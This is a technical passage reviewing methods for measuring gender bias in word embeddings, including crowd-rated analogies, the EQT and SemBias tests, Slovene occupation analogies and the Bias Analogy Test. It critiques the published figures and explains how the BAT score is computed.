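Ten workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, judged each of the top 150 pairs from the Google News embedding. They indicated whether the pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked about stereotypes and not about bias because people agree more on the stereotypes of their culture and may be more comfortable reporting them. According to the paper, at least five workers rated 72 of the 150 pairs as appropriate, and at least five rated 29 as stereotyped. These are some of the votes:

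| *She* is to … as *he* is to … | Appropriate | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| midwife, doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing, carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse, surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| hairdresser, barber | 6 | 5 |
| convent, monastery | 8 | 3 |
| queen, king | 10 | 0 |
| kinda, guy | 1 | 0 |

The two categories overlap, as *hairdresser* and *barber* show, and some pairs fit neither.

The stereotyped share fell from 19% to 6% after hard debiasing, which removes the gender component from words on a neutral list. Soft debiasing, which trades some of that removal for keeping the original similarities between words, was less effective. The full list of votes shows that the 19% and 6% figures match a stricter rule than the one in the text. They count pairs with six or more stereotype votes, of which there were 29 before hard debiasing and 9 after. With a threshold of five votes, the counts are 38 and 13, so the share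 falls from 25% to 9%. The drop is about as steep either way, but comparing a new embedding with the 19% figure requires the six-vote threshold.

Much of the drop follows from the arithmetic. If x and y are both on the neutral list, debiasing sets their gender components to zero, so x − y is perpendicular to the gender direction. If *she* and *he* are among the equalised pairs, they now differ only along that direction. The pair's score is then exactly 0, even if the two vectors still carry information about gender in other directions. Only pairs with at least one word outside the neutral list can therefore appear on the new list of analogies. Consistent with this, each of the nine pairs that still had six or more stereotype votes, including *hostess–bartender*, *ballerina–dancer* and *maid–housekeeper*, contains one of the 218 words that the researchers had picked by hand as gender-specific.

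Another problem is that the rating form gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, so the nine votes each for *nurse–surgeon* and *registered nurse–physician* are not quite independent judgements. That example can't explain the result for *sewing–carpentry* in the same way. In a separate task, ten workers rated each occupation word as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings correlated moderately with the words' positions between *she* and *he* in the embedding (rank correlation 0.51).

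The percentage is a share of the top 150 pairs, many of which, like *queen–king* and *aunt–uncle*, differ in gender by definition. A longer or shorter list would probably give a different percentage.

### How the settings change the answer

Nissim and colleagues regard the pair formula as less open to subjective choices than an ordinary query, because the user supplies two words instead of three. But it has settings of its own. To show their effect, they fixed one word of the pair as *doctor*, searched for its partner in man : doctor :: woman : X, and varied δ and the number of words searched:

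| δ | 10,000 or 25,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 or 250,000 words | 500,000 words or all 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

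The 2016 settings, δ = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, give *midwife*. Lowering δ to 0.8, which raises the minimum cosine from 0.5 to 0.68, gives the harmless *doctors*. Doubling the vocabulary gives *gynecologist*, which may only reflect who the patients are. Nissim and colleagues point out that nobody can tune δ against correct answers, because bias queries have none. They varied the settings for only one query, not the full list of 150 pairs, so the table shows that the settings matter but not how much they would change the 19%.

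Allowing the program to return the query words hardly helps here, although it changed the answer from *nurse* to *doctor* under 3CosAdd. The offset from *doctor* to itself is the zero vector, which scores 0, so *doctor* ranks last among the candidates. It becomes the answer only when δ is 0.5 or less, which presumably excludes every other word. When δ is 1.5 or more, even words with slightly negative cosines pass, and the answer is *she*.

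The formula also does poorly on ordinary analogies. Nissim and colleagues measured its accuracy on the Google set at 4%, or 11% with the restrictions lifted, though its designers did not intend it for questions with one right answer. With the full vocabulary, it completes man : computer programmer :: woman : X with *schoolteacher*, whereas 3CosAdd gives *homemaker*.

### Checking answers against a list of synonyms

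Hiring ten raters per analogy is slow and expensive, and a new embedding requires new ratings. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, wanted a test without crowd workers. Their Embedding Quality Test (EQT) treats the occupation itself as the unbiased answer and accepts other words for it. It works as follows:

1. Take a set E of gendered word pairs, such as *man* and *woman*, and the list of k occupation words from the 2016 study.
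2. For each occupation p, collect its plurals and synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
3. For each gendered pair and each occupation, run the analogy query, for example man : woman :: doctor : X.
4. Set Q = 1 if the answer is in the collected list for that occupation, and Q = 0 if it is not.
5. Average Q over all |E| × k queries.

A score of 1 would mean that changing the gender never changes the occupation. The paper does not specify whether the program may return the occupation word itself. The usual exclusion rule prevents this, which is one reason to accept plurals and synonyms.

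Dev and Phillips trained GloVe vectors on 4.57 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared several ways of debiasing them. Projection removes the gender component from every word in the vocabulary, with no list of exceptions. They computed the gender direction once from word pairs and once from common first names. They also tried editing the corpus by swapping the members of 75 gendered pairs, such as *he* and *she*, wherever they occurred. The last column gives accuracy on the Google analogy set:

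| Embedding | EQT | Ordinary analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.128 | 0.623 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.145 | 0.561 |
| Projection (direction from word pairs) | 0.283 | 0.565 |
| Projection (direction from names) | 0.291 | 0.584 |
| Every gendered word swapped in the corpus | 0.085 | 0.321 |

As Dev and Phillips acknowledge, the test does not check whether a wrong answer makes sense, so the original score of 0.128 does not mean that the other 87% of answers are stereotypes. Completing man : woman :: doctor : X with the stereotyped answer *nurse* scores 0, as does completing it with a nonsensical answer like *chair*. An embedding can therefore get a low score because it is poor overall. The swapped corpus may be an example, since it has the lowest EQT score and solves only about half as many ordinary analogies as the original.

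WordNet also causes errors in the other direction, where harmless answers count as failures. It does not list *psychologist* as a synonym of *psychiatrist*, so answering one for the other is a failure even though the difference has nothing to do with gender. *Archeologist* fails as an answer for *archaeologist* because the spelling differs by one letter. Such errors can affect the comparison of methods. In the paper's example man : woman :: doctor : X, the original embedding returns *nurse*, the hard-debiased one *surgeon* and the projected one *physician*. WordNet lists *physician* as a synonym of *doctor* but *surgeon* as a kind of doctor, so hard debiasing gets no credit for replacing *nurse* with *surgeon*.

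Dev and Phillips mention that one could restrict the search to the list of occupations, which would rule out *chair*. That would still leave *nurse* and *surgeon* with the same score. (The Bias Analogy Test avoids synonym lists by comparing the stereotyped answer with chosen rival words.)

The jump to 0.29 after projection also has an explanation that gives projection less credit. Projection removes the gender component from *man* and *woman* too, and Dev and Phillips expect simple pairs such as *he* and *she* to end up in almost the same place. The offset between them then nearly disappears, and a query about *doctor* essentially returns the nearest neighbour of *doctor*. In that case, the score is roughly the share of occupations whose nearest neighbour is a plural or a listed synonym. If so, 0.29 may be close to the highest score possible with these vectors and this synonym list, and the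 remaining 71% is weak evidence of bias.

### SemBias and the four-way choice

Another way to avoid open-ended answers is to give the program a short list of options. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, built a dataset called SemBias in which each item consists of four word pairs:

- a definition pair, whose words differ in gender by definition, such as *waiter–waitress*;
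- a stereotype pair, such as *doctor–nurse*;
- two pairs of related words that have nothing to do with gender, such as *dog–cat* and *cup–lid*.

The program computes the cosine between he − she and the offset of each pair, and chooses the pair with the highest value. The result is how often it chose a definition pair, a stereotype pair or one of the unrelated pairs (labelled "None"). Choosing at random would give 25%, 25% and 50%. The test needs no distance limit because the researchers fixed the pairs in advance.

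SemBias has 440 items because Zhao and colleagues combined each of 22 definition pairs with each of 20 stereotype pairs. They drew the unrelated pairs from 29 pairs in an older dataset of word relations. They made SemBias to test GN-GloVe, their version of GloVe, which reserves one dimension for gender and trains the others to be neutral. Training pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition apart in the reserved dimension. It used 20 of the 22 definition pairs in this way. The other two, combined with the 20 stereotype pairs, form a held-out subset of 40 items.

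Zhao and colleagues trained all three embeddings below on Wikipedia. Figures are percentages:

| Embedding | Definition | Stereotype | None | Definition (subset) | Stereotype (subset) | None (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
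| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

On the subset, the hard-debiased vectors do almost exactly as well as random choice. This would happen if the debiasing program had wrongly put the words of the two held-out pairs on its neutral list and removed the gender component from their vectors.

SemBias compares stereotype pairs with definition pairs, so an embedding can do well on it either by weakening the gender component of *doctor–nurse* or by strengthening that of *waiter–waitress*. If the cosines are 0.3 for *doctor–nurse* and 0.6 for *waiter–waitress* (invented figures), the definition pair scores higher, and the stereotype remains in the vectors without affecting the result. GN-GloVe seems to have gained a good deal in the second way. Its occupation words had an average gender component of 0.052, compared with 0.080 for GloVe and 0.019 for the hard-debiased vectors,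 which did much worse on SemBias.

Zhao and colleagues also used the embeddings in a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. With GloVe, the program's accuracy (F1 score) was 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with hard debiasing, so by this measure too, GN-GloVe had the best SemBias score but was not the least biased.

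*Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) says that GN-GloVe does well on SemBias but "does not generalise well" to the subset, where its score drops from 97.7% to 75%. Ordinary GloVe's score drops by the same 22.7 points, from 80.2% to 57.5%, but it never trained on any of the definition pairs as gender examples, so its drop can't be a failure to generalise from them. The two held-out pairs therefore seem harder than the average pair, which may explain much of GN-GloVe's drop as well.

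Forty items are also very few. For a score of 57.5% (23 out of 40), the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 73%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes 40 independent questions and the subset has only two definition pairs. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* uses intervals of this kind to call an improvement on the subset statistically significant, but the data can't support that claim.

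Scores on the subset vary widely. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) reports results for five embeddings, one of which selected the definition pair in 86% of the full set but only 10% of the subset, well below chance. Even the same vectors can give different results. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, report 50% on the subset for the Google News embedding, while a 2023 study reports 60%, a difference of four items. On the full set, the two studies nearly agree, at 83.0% and 82.6%.

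### A comparison from 2023, and a confusing name

That later study is Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*. It applied soft and hard debiasing to three widely used embeddings and measured the results with four tests, one of them SemBias. These are its percentages for the full set:

| Embedding | Version | Definition | Stereotype | None |
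|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | original | 82.6 | 13.4 | 3.9 |
| word2vec | soft | 82.3 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| word2vec | hard | 79.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| fastText | original | 91.1 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| fastText | soft | 77.7 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| fastText | hard | 82.0 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| GloVe | original | 83.5 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| GloVe | soft | 77.0 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| GloVe | hard | 80.9 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

The other tests mostly suggested that debiasing had worked. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares the average similarities of two word lists to male and female words. For science and arts words in word2vec, the WEAT score fell from 0.90 to −0.01 with soft debiasing and 0.00 with hard debiasing. Another test ranks a list of words by their similarity to male words and again by their similarity to female words, then measures how well the two rankings agree. For words about appearance in word2vec, the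 rank correlation rose from 0.363 to 0.879 with soft debiasing and 0.904 with hard debiasing. A third test, based on a sentiment classifier, showed smaller and less consistent improvements.

Fersini and colleagues concluded that SemBias contradicts these results because, in their view, the lower Definition scores suggest that bias is still present. But in their own figures, the program chose stereotype pairs less often and unrelated pairs more often in all six debiased versions. In the text, they credit only soft debiasing with an improvement on stereotypes, though the stereotype scores for hard debiasing fell as well. The lower Definition scores mean that the program became worse at recognising *gentleman–lady* as a gender pair. That loss of legitimate information would matter to anyone using the vectors, but it isn't evidence of a stereotype.

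If we exclude the unrelated pairs, the share of GloVe's remaining choices that are stereotypes falls from 12.1% to 9.1% with soft debiasing and to 8.9% with hard debiasing. This share falls in five of the six debiased versions and rises slightly in the sixth, hard-debiased fastText, from 6.7% to 6.9%. The improvement is therefore modest, whereas some of the WEAT scores suggest that the bias nearly disappears. Readers need all three SemBias percentages to see this, because the Definition score alone doesn't show whether the errors are stereotypes or unrelated pairs.

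This four-way choice comes from Zhao and colleagues, but Fersini and colleagues call it the "Bias Analogy Test" and credit it to Dev and Phillips, who proposed a different test, EQT. Lauscher and colleagues use the same name for a score based on how candidate answers rank. Both tests are abbreviated BAT and produce numbers between 0 and 1, so a reader could easily mistake one test's results for the other's. Results labelled Definition, Stereotype and None come from SemBias, even if a paper uses another name for the test.

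### Occupations in Slovene

English queries about doctors and programmers have no agreed answer because English mostly uses the same word for men and women. In Slovene, a male doctor is a *zdravnik* and a female doctor is a *zdravnica*. The query man : zdravnik :: woman : X therefore has a correct answer that differs from all three query words, so excluding those words from the results doesn't remove it.

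Supej, Ulčar and colleagues (2020) compared a range of Slovene embeddings on gendered occupation analogies in *Primerjava slovenskih besednih vektorskih vložitev z vidika spola na analogijah poklicev*. They collected 234 such pairs from the official classification of occupations, ran each query in both directions, and counted how often the correct form came first, in the top five or in the top ten. They used either the pair *man* and *woman* or the average offset of twelve gendered pairs, which usually worked better. They also tried merging the inflected forms of each word.

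The best embedding for finding female forms, a fastText model, ranked the correct one first in 76% of cases and in the top ten in 90%. The figures for a word2vec model were 40% and 59%. These scores count as failures both words that were ranked too low and words that were missing from the model's vocabulary. The word2vec model had vectors for 98.7% of the male forms but only 66.7% of the female ones. The missing words included the terms for a female car mechanic and a female carpenter. Some models also lacked male forms, including those for a seamstress and a beautician.

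The handling of missing words can create an apparent gender difference. For another fastText model, Supej and colleagues report that 68.5% of queries from male to female forms were correct, against 94.7% from female to male. Those figures leave out queries whose input word is missing but count a missing answer as an error. Since most of the missing words are female forms, this rule mostly removes impossible queries from the female-to-male score and keeps them in the male-to-female score. When every missing word counts as an error, the figures are 67.9% and 68.8%. The imbalance is therefore almost entirely in the vocabulary rather than the offsets. A shortage of words for women in certain jobs is arguably a bias too, but removing a gender direction from the vectors won't fix it.

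Wrong answers were sometimes stereotyped. For man : miner :: woman : X, the word2vec model's top results included the Slovene words for *Barbie*, *witch*, *prostitute*, *princess* and *stripper*. Across all queries from male forms, the most frequent words in its top-ten results were *cook* (44 times), *housewife* (38) and *seamstress* (33), all in the female form. For queries from female forms, the most frequent were *orthopaedist* and *writer* (14 each).

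Supej and colleagues suggest that the same few words recur because the vocabulary of female occupations is small. They also suspect, but did not test, that some vectors are so central that they are close neighbours of many unrelated words. Neither idea explains why the recurring words are *cook* and *housewife* and not, say, *judge*. But both explanations imply that a stereotyped answer to the query about a miner may have little to do with mining.

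Before filtering, the occupation in the query ranked first in 6% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the method. For two fastText models trained on the same corpus, the figure was 14% with 100 dimensions and 51% with 300. The tendency to return the input word, which makes English bias queries hard to interpret, therefore depends heavily on technical choices unrelated to gender.

A high score on the Slovene test is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. Many female forms differ from the male ones by a regular ending, which fastText can learn from spelling because it builds its vectors partly from fragments of words. An embedding could match every male form with its female form, such as *zdravnik* with *zdravnica*, and still place the female forms closer than the male forms to words for housework or low pay.

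## Choosing target and attribute words and building the queries

The counting tests all need some resource besides the embedding, such as crowd workers' votes, synonyms from WordNet or a ready-made set of word pairs. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, proposed a Bias Analogy Test (BAT) that needs only four lists of words. They offered it as an alternative to EQT, which uses lists of synonyms. BAT builds queries with a stereotyped answer rather than an unbiased one, and counts how often that answer ranks above rival words from the opposing list.

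A bias specification consists of four lists of words. The target terms, T1 and T2, are the words being tested for bias, such as science words and art words. The attribute terms, A1 and A2, are opposed sets of words to compare them with, such as male and female words. The order of the lists encodes the stereotype BAT tests for, which pairs T1 with A1 and T2 with A2. Lauscher and colleagues call a specification with all four lists explicit. An implicit one has only the two target lists, so it leaves open which attributes the bias involves.

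### From four lists to 57,344 comparisons

One of their two English examples is test 8 of the WEAT collection, which concerns gender, science and art:

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| T1, science | science, technology, physics, chemistry, Einstein, NASA, experiment, astronomy |
| T2, art | poetry, art, Shakespeare, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama |
| A1, male | brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him |
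| A2, female | sister, mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her |

BAT takes one word from each list and reads the four as a biased analogy, t1 − t2 ≈ a1 − a2. Solving this for a1 and for a2 gives two queries:

q1 = t1 − t2 + a2, with a1 as the expected answer
q2 = a1 − t1 + t2, with a2 as the expected answer

For *physics*, *poetry*, *brother* and *sister*, they look like this:

| Query | Expected answer | Rival words |
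|---|---|---|
| q1 = physics − poetry + sister | brother | mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her |
| q2 = brother − physics + poetry | sister | father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him |

The query q1 is poetry : physics :: sister : X. If the offset from *poetry* to *physics* points in a male direction, adding it to *sister* should give a vector closer to *brother* than to *mother* or *aunt*.

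Just after describing q1, Lauscher and colleagues give an example that is easy to misread. They say that *woman* should rank above *father* or *boy* for the query "man − programmer + homemaker". This is an example of q2, because it starts from an attribute word, subtracts a T1 word and adds a T2 word. The matching q1 would be "programmer − homemaker + woman", where *man* should rank above words like *mother* and *girl*. The formulas are consistent, so anyone writing the code should follow them rather than the example.

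Four lists of eight words each give 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 quadruples and therefore 8,192 queries. Each query has seven rivals, which makes 57,344 comparisons. The totals grow quickly with list length. WEAT test 1, on flowers and insects, has 25 words in each list and produces 18.75 million comparisons.

The effective sample sizes are much smaller than these counts because the queries reuse the same vectors and words. The vector q1 does not contain a1, so the eight quadruples that differ only in a1 all share one query vector. The same is true of q2 and a2. The 8,192 queries in test 8 therefore use only 1,024 different vectors, all built from 32 words. Each target word appears in an eighth of the comparisons. An attribute word can be part of the query, the expected answer or a rival, so it appears in three sixteenths of them, or 10,752. One poorly chosen word can noticeably shift the score.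 A margin of error calculated as if the comparisons were independent will be far too narrow, so it would be better to calculate it by resampling the words.

### Which lists are the targets?

BAT ranks only attribute words. In test 8 the science and art words supply the offset, and the program ranks *brother*, *sister* and the other gender words. If someone enters the gender words as targets instead, q1 becomes, for example, brother − sister + poetry. *Physics* then has to rank above *literature*, *drama* and *dance*, which are already close to *poetry*, so the same embedding could well score lower. WEAT is less sensitive to this choice. When all four lists have the same length, its basic statistic is the same either way, although the standardised effect size can change.

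Such a swap can easily happen by accident because the names are not standard. WEFE's *Bias Measurement*, the guide to a Python library of bias tests, defines targets as words for social groups and attributes as traits, occupations and the like, so it uses male and female words as targets and science and arts as attributes. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021), which presents a platform that includes BAT, also uses male and female words to explain targets, with *programmer* and *homemaker* as attributes. But its table of the ten WEAT tests lists science and arts as the targets of test 8, while the targets of test 6 are male and female first names and the attributes are career and family words. Running BAT on these tests as they stand means ranking career and family words in test 6 and gender words in test 8, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

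The order within each pair of lists matters too. Swapping A1 and A2 tests the opposite stereotype, with queries such as physics − poetry + brother, where the expected answer is *sister*. Swapping T1 and T2 as well restores the original test. The two directions use different queries, so their scores need not add up to 100%. Running both is still a good control, like swapping *man* and *woman* in a single query, because the closeness of *sister* to *brother* raises both scores. If the reversed lists score higher, the embedding may have the opposite bias, or someone may have entered the lists in the wrong order.

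### Pairs that do not match

Some methods need matched pairs, such as *man* with *woman* and *father* with *mother*. Lauscher and colleagues found this too restrictive when designing their debiasing method. They argued that if two lists are opposites, any word from one minus any word from the other should give a meaningful direction. BAT likewise uses every combination, and Friedrich and colleagues note that the target lists can differ in length.

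Using unmatched pairs is convenient because it would be hard to say which art word is the counterpart of *chemistry*. But the words in an unmatched pair differ in more than the intended way. Subtracting *Shakespeare* from *Einstein* roughly cancels out being a famous man, whereas subtracting *dance* does not. These extra differences may largely cancel when a method averages many offsets into one direction. BAT scores each combination separately, so they can affect the outcome of individual comparisons.

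The attribute lists in test 8 have a similar problem, because each contains five family words and three pronouns. For physics − poetry + sister, one of the expected answers is *his* and one of the rivals is *mother*, which has an advantage because it is a family word like *sister*. In about 20% of the comparisons, the rival is the same kind of word as the attribute word in the query and the expected answer is not. In about 27%, the expected answer is the same kind of word and the rival is not, which favours the stereotyped answer. Nearly half of the comparisons therefore set a family word against a pronoun, and the result may have little to do with science or art. Using only family words or only pronouns would avoid this.

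In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested how much the pairing of words affects the method Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find a gender direction. In embeddings trained on about 8,900 *New York Times* articles, the original gender pairs again gave one dominant direction. When they shuffled the pairs, so that a male word could be matched with any of the female words, no single direction dominated, and the words at its two ends were less clearly male and female. But for words about social class, shuffled pairs gave a stronger common direction than deliberate pairs like *richest* and *poorest*. For lists of names, shuffling made no significant difference.

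### Words that bring in something else

The WEAT lists come from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times people's responses to words. People who see *novel* next to *poetry* and *drama* know it means a book, but a word embedding has one vector for all the senses of *novel*.

Anyone who expands a word list automatically should read the result before using it, because the expansion can add unsuitable words. To get more words for training their debiasing methods, Lauscher and colleagues added the nearest neighbours of each listed word, taken from an embedding adjusted to favour true similarity over mere association. In the expanded lists in their appendix, the art list gained *new* and *untried*, evidently from the adjective *novel*. The male list gained *helium*, presumably because its chemical symbol is He, and also *herself*. A filter removed neighbours that were already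 in one of the other original lists, but *herself* was not in any of them. In the test on flowers and insects, *cricket* seems to have added *batsman* and *wicket* to the insect list, and *pansy* probably added several anti-gay slurs to the flower list. These additions did not directly affect their BAT scores, since they tested with the original words only.

A list can also contain the bias it is supposed to detect. The query Einstein − dance + sister may lead to *brother* because Einstein was male, whatever the embedding associates with science. *Shakespeare*, also a man's name, has the opposite effect, but the two can offset each other only if both names stay in the lists. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and found more serious cases. A list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, and a list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*.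 The widely used list of unpleasant words contains *cancer*, which some texts may mention more often in connection with certain groups.

Names are especially difficult. Two of the lists were surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans, and both included *Harris* and *Robinson*. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between the two lists in a pair, then scored how far apart the lists were in that ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. The surname lists scored 0.05, whereas a pair of female and male lists scored 0.91. In BAT, an overlap between A1 and A2 would produce comparisons of a word with itself.

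Rare words also cause problems because their vectors are learned from few examples. Test 8 pairs *hers* with *his*, which is much more common. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already shown that WEAT can give misleading results when paired words differ in frequency, and that a suitable choice of words can produce almost any desired result.

### Words that are not in the vocabulary

Many embeddings contain only lower-case words, so a search for *Einstein*, *NASA* or *Shakespeare* finds nothing. In WEFE's example, which uses a lower-case GloVe embedding trained on tweets, the science list loses two of its eight words (25%). The library returns no score because, by default, it allows each list to lose at most 20% of its words. The art list loses only one of its eight words, which is within the limit.

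Other programs may skip missing words without a warning. Lauscher and colleagues' plots of their fastText vectors show only 29 of the 32 words, without *Einstein*, *NASA* and *Shakespeare*. They do not say how they treated missing words, but if BAT also ran without these three, the test had 2,688 quadruples and 37,632 comparisons, about a third fewer than with the full lists. A report of a BAT score should therefore list the words that the program found.

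Converting the lists to lower case usually solves the problem, but it can make a name identical to an ordinary word. In the same GloVe embedding, WEFE at first found none of the 66 first names in a test on race. After conversion to lower case, only *wardell* was missing, but the vectors for *frank*, *amber*, *heather* and *ebony* mix their uses as names and as ordinary words.

### Translating the lists

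In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) automatically translated the WEAT lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, and had native speakers correct the results. They left the names untranslated and dropped four of the ten tests because most of the American names in them were missing from the other languages' vocabularies.

Where a translation revealed a person's gender, they included both forms, such as German *Freund* and *Freundin* for *friend*, because a list of grammatically masculine words could seem male-biased for purely grammatical reasons. This solution does not work for academic subjects. *Physik*, for example, is feminine in German and has no masculine form, so the text an embedding learns from regularly pairs it with feminine articles and adjective endings.

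Turkish has the opposite problem. It uses the same pronoun, *o*, for *he* and *she*, so six of the sixteen gender words in test 8 have no distinct translation. Even apart from this, the Turkish results are hard to interpret because two similar tests disagree. Tests 7 and 8 both measure whether arts words are more closely associated with female words than words for a technical field are (mathematics in test 7, science in test 8). In English fastText vectors, both gave a WEAT effect size of 1.30. In Turkish, test 8 showed a strong stereotype, with an effect size of 1.72, but test 7 showed the reverse association, at −0.88.

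Even a perfect translation would test only for stereotypes chosen for English. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a report from a European research project, describes tools for several European languages that account for regional and cultural aspects the project's own researchers identified.

### How much the choice of words changes the result

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured this for scores that say whether a single word leans male or female. Each score depends on a base pair, such as *she* and *he*. They used the Google News vectors, 320 occupations and the ten gender pairs from the 2016 study, and compared three kinds of score:

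- the difference between the word's cosine similarities to the two words of the base pair;
- the component of the word's unscaled vector along the offset between those two words;
- the difference between the numbers of female-leaning and male-leaning words among the word's 100 nearest neighbours.

If these scores reflect a social bias, reasonable changes to the words should rarely change the direction of the lean. The table shows the agreement in direction after various changes, measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

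| Change | Cosine difference | Component | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base pair | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Base pair capitalised (*She*, *He*) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Occupation in the plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Occupation capitalised | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Occupation in all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs on the cosine and component scores, and fewer than 15% did on the neighbour score. With *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leans male on the cosine score but *surgeons* leans female. On the component score, *surgeon* switches to leaning female when *woman* and *man* replace *she* and *he*. Replacing *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* reversed the direction for 91 of the 320 occupations, even though these two pairs are the textbook example of parallel offsets.

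Some reversals mean little, because the score of a word with almost no lean can switch sign after a tiny change. But changing the base pair moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary in 66% to 71% of cases, so tiny changes don't explain the whole result. The choice of words also mattered more than the formula, since the cosine and component scores agreed well (0.83 on average) when the base pair stayed the same.

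BAT may be somewhat more stable than these scores. If most words are closer to *guy* than to *gal*, that pair will make nearly every occupation look male. BAT subtracts one target word from another, which removes a shift that both share. It also averages over many attribute words, such as *brother*, *his* and *grandfather*, but the result still depends on which words someone picked. WEAT averages too, and in one set of English word2vec vectors Lauscher and Glavaš found an effect size of 1.28 for mathematics against arts but a statistically insignificant 0.39 for science against arts.

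Like Schluter, Zhang and colleagues argue that the offset hardly matters in analogies, because *man* and *woman* are so similar (cosine 0.77 in the Google News vectors). They conclude that *homemaker* is returned because it is similar to *computer programmer* (cosine 0.50), not because of gender bias. This conclusion goes too far, because the similarity explains why *homemaker* was a candidate but not why it ranked above other neighbours of *computer programmer*.

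The point about similar words does apply to BAT's target lists, because the more alike t1 and t2 are, the less their offset moves the query away from the attribute word. Antoniak and Mimno found that, in randomly generated pairs of lists, a single direction explained less of the variation in the offsets when the two lists were more similar (correlation −0.67). *Surgeon* and *doctor* would therefore make poor opposing targets, even if people have different stereotypes about them.

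The choice of word list can also change the answer to a research question. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies do. They took six lists of female words from published papers and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words in embeddings trained on the two kinds of review. All six lists gave similar results for romance, but the results for history and biography varied so widely that some lists showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none.

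Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing any list with alternatives before relying on it. For BAT, this could mean leaving out each of the 32 words in turn and then replacing the family words with others such as *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl*. If the score changes substantially, it reflects the choice of words as much as the embedding. Other researchers can repeat these checks only if they have the exact words. While collecting their 178 lists, Antoniak and Mimno found more than one project whose own sources contradicted each other, and one paper whose full list they could not find.

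## Ranking the candidates and computing the bias score

To compute the BAT score, a program measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from each query to the expected answer and to each rival word. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the expected answer is nearer. Bias in the target words raises this percentage, but the way the attribute words cluster can also raise it, and a few lines of algebra separate the two effects.

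### The scoring rule

Lauscher and colleagues define the score in words. In pseudocode, with the simplest reading of their definition, it is:

```
wins = 0
total = 0
for each t1 in T1, t2 in T2, a1 in A1, a2 in A2:
    q1 = t1 - t2 + a2
    for each r in A2 except a2:
        total = total + 1
        if distance(q1, a1) < distance(q1, r): wins = wins + 1
    q2 = a1 - t1 + t2
    for each r in A1 except a1:
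        total = total + 1
        if distance(q2, a2) < distance(q2, r): wins = wins + 1
score = 100 * wins / total
```

For the query physics − poetry + sister, the program checks whether *brother* is nearer than each of its seven rivals, starting with *mother* and *aunt*. If *brother* is nearer than five of them, the query adds five wins and seven comparisons. The rule leaves out *sister*, which would be very hard to beat because the query starts from it.

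Descriptions of the test differ on which words to rank. Lauscher and colleagues rank the whole vector space, as does *AraWEAT* (Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues, 2020), which applies the test to Arabic. Friedrich and colleagues rank only the attribute words. The score is the same either way, because whether *brother* ranks above *mother* depends only on their distances from the query. Other words ranked between them change their positions in the list but not their order. Unlike the answer to a single query, the score doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. It also takes little computation. Test 8 needs about 15,000 distances and no sorting.

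The published descriptions leave two other choices open. One is whether to pool the results for q1 and q2, as the pseudocode does, or to compute a percentage for each and average the two. The choice makes no difference if A1 and A2 have the same length, because each query type then contributes the same number of comparisons. With eight words in A1 and five in A2, q2 would supply 64% of the pooled comparisons but count for only half of the average.

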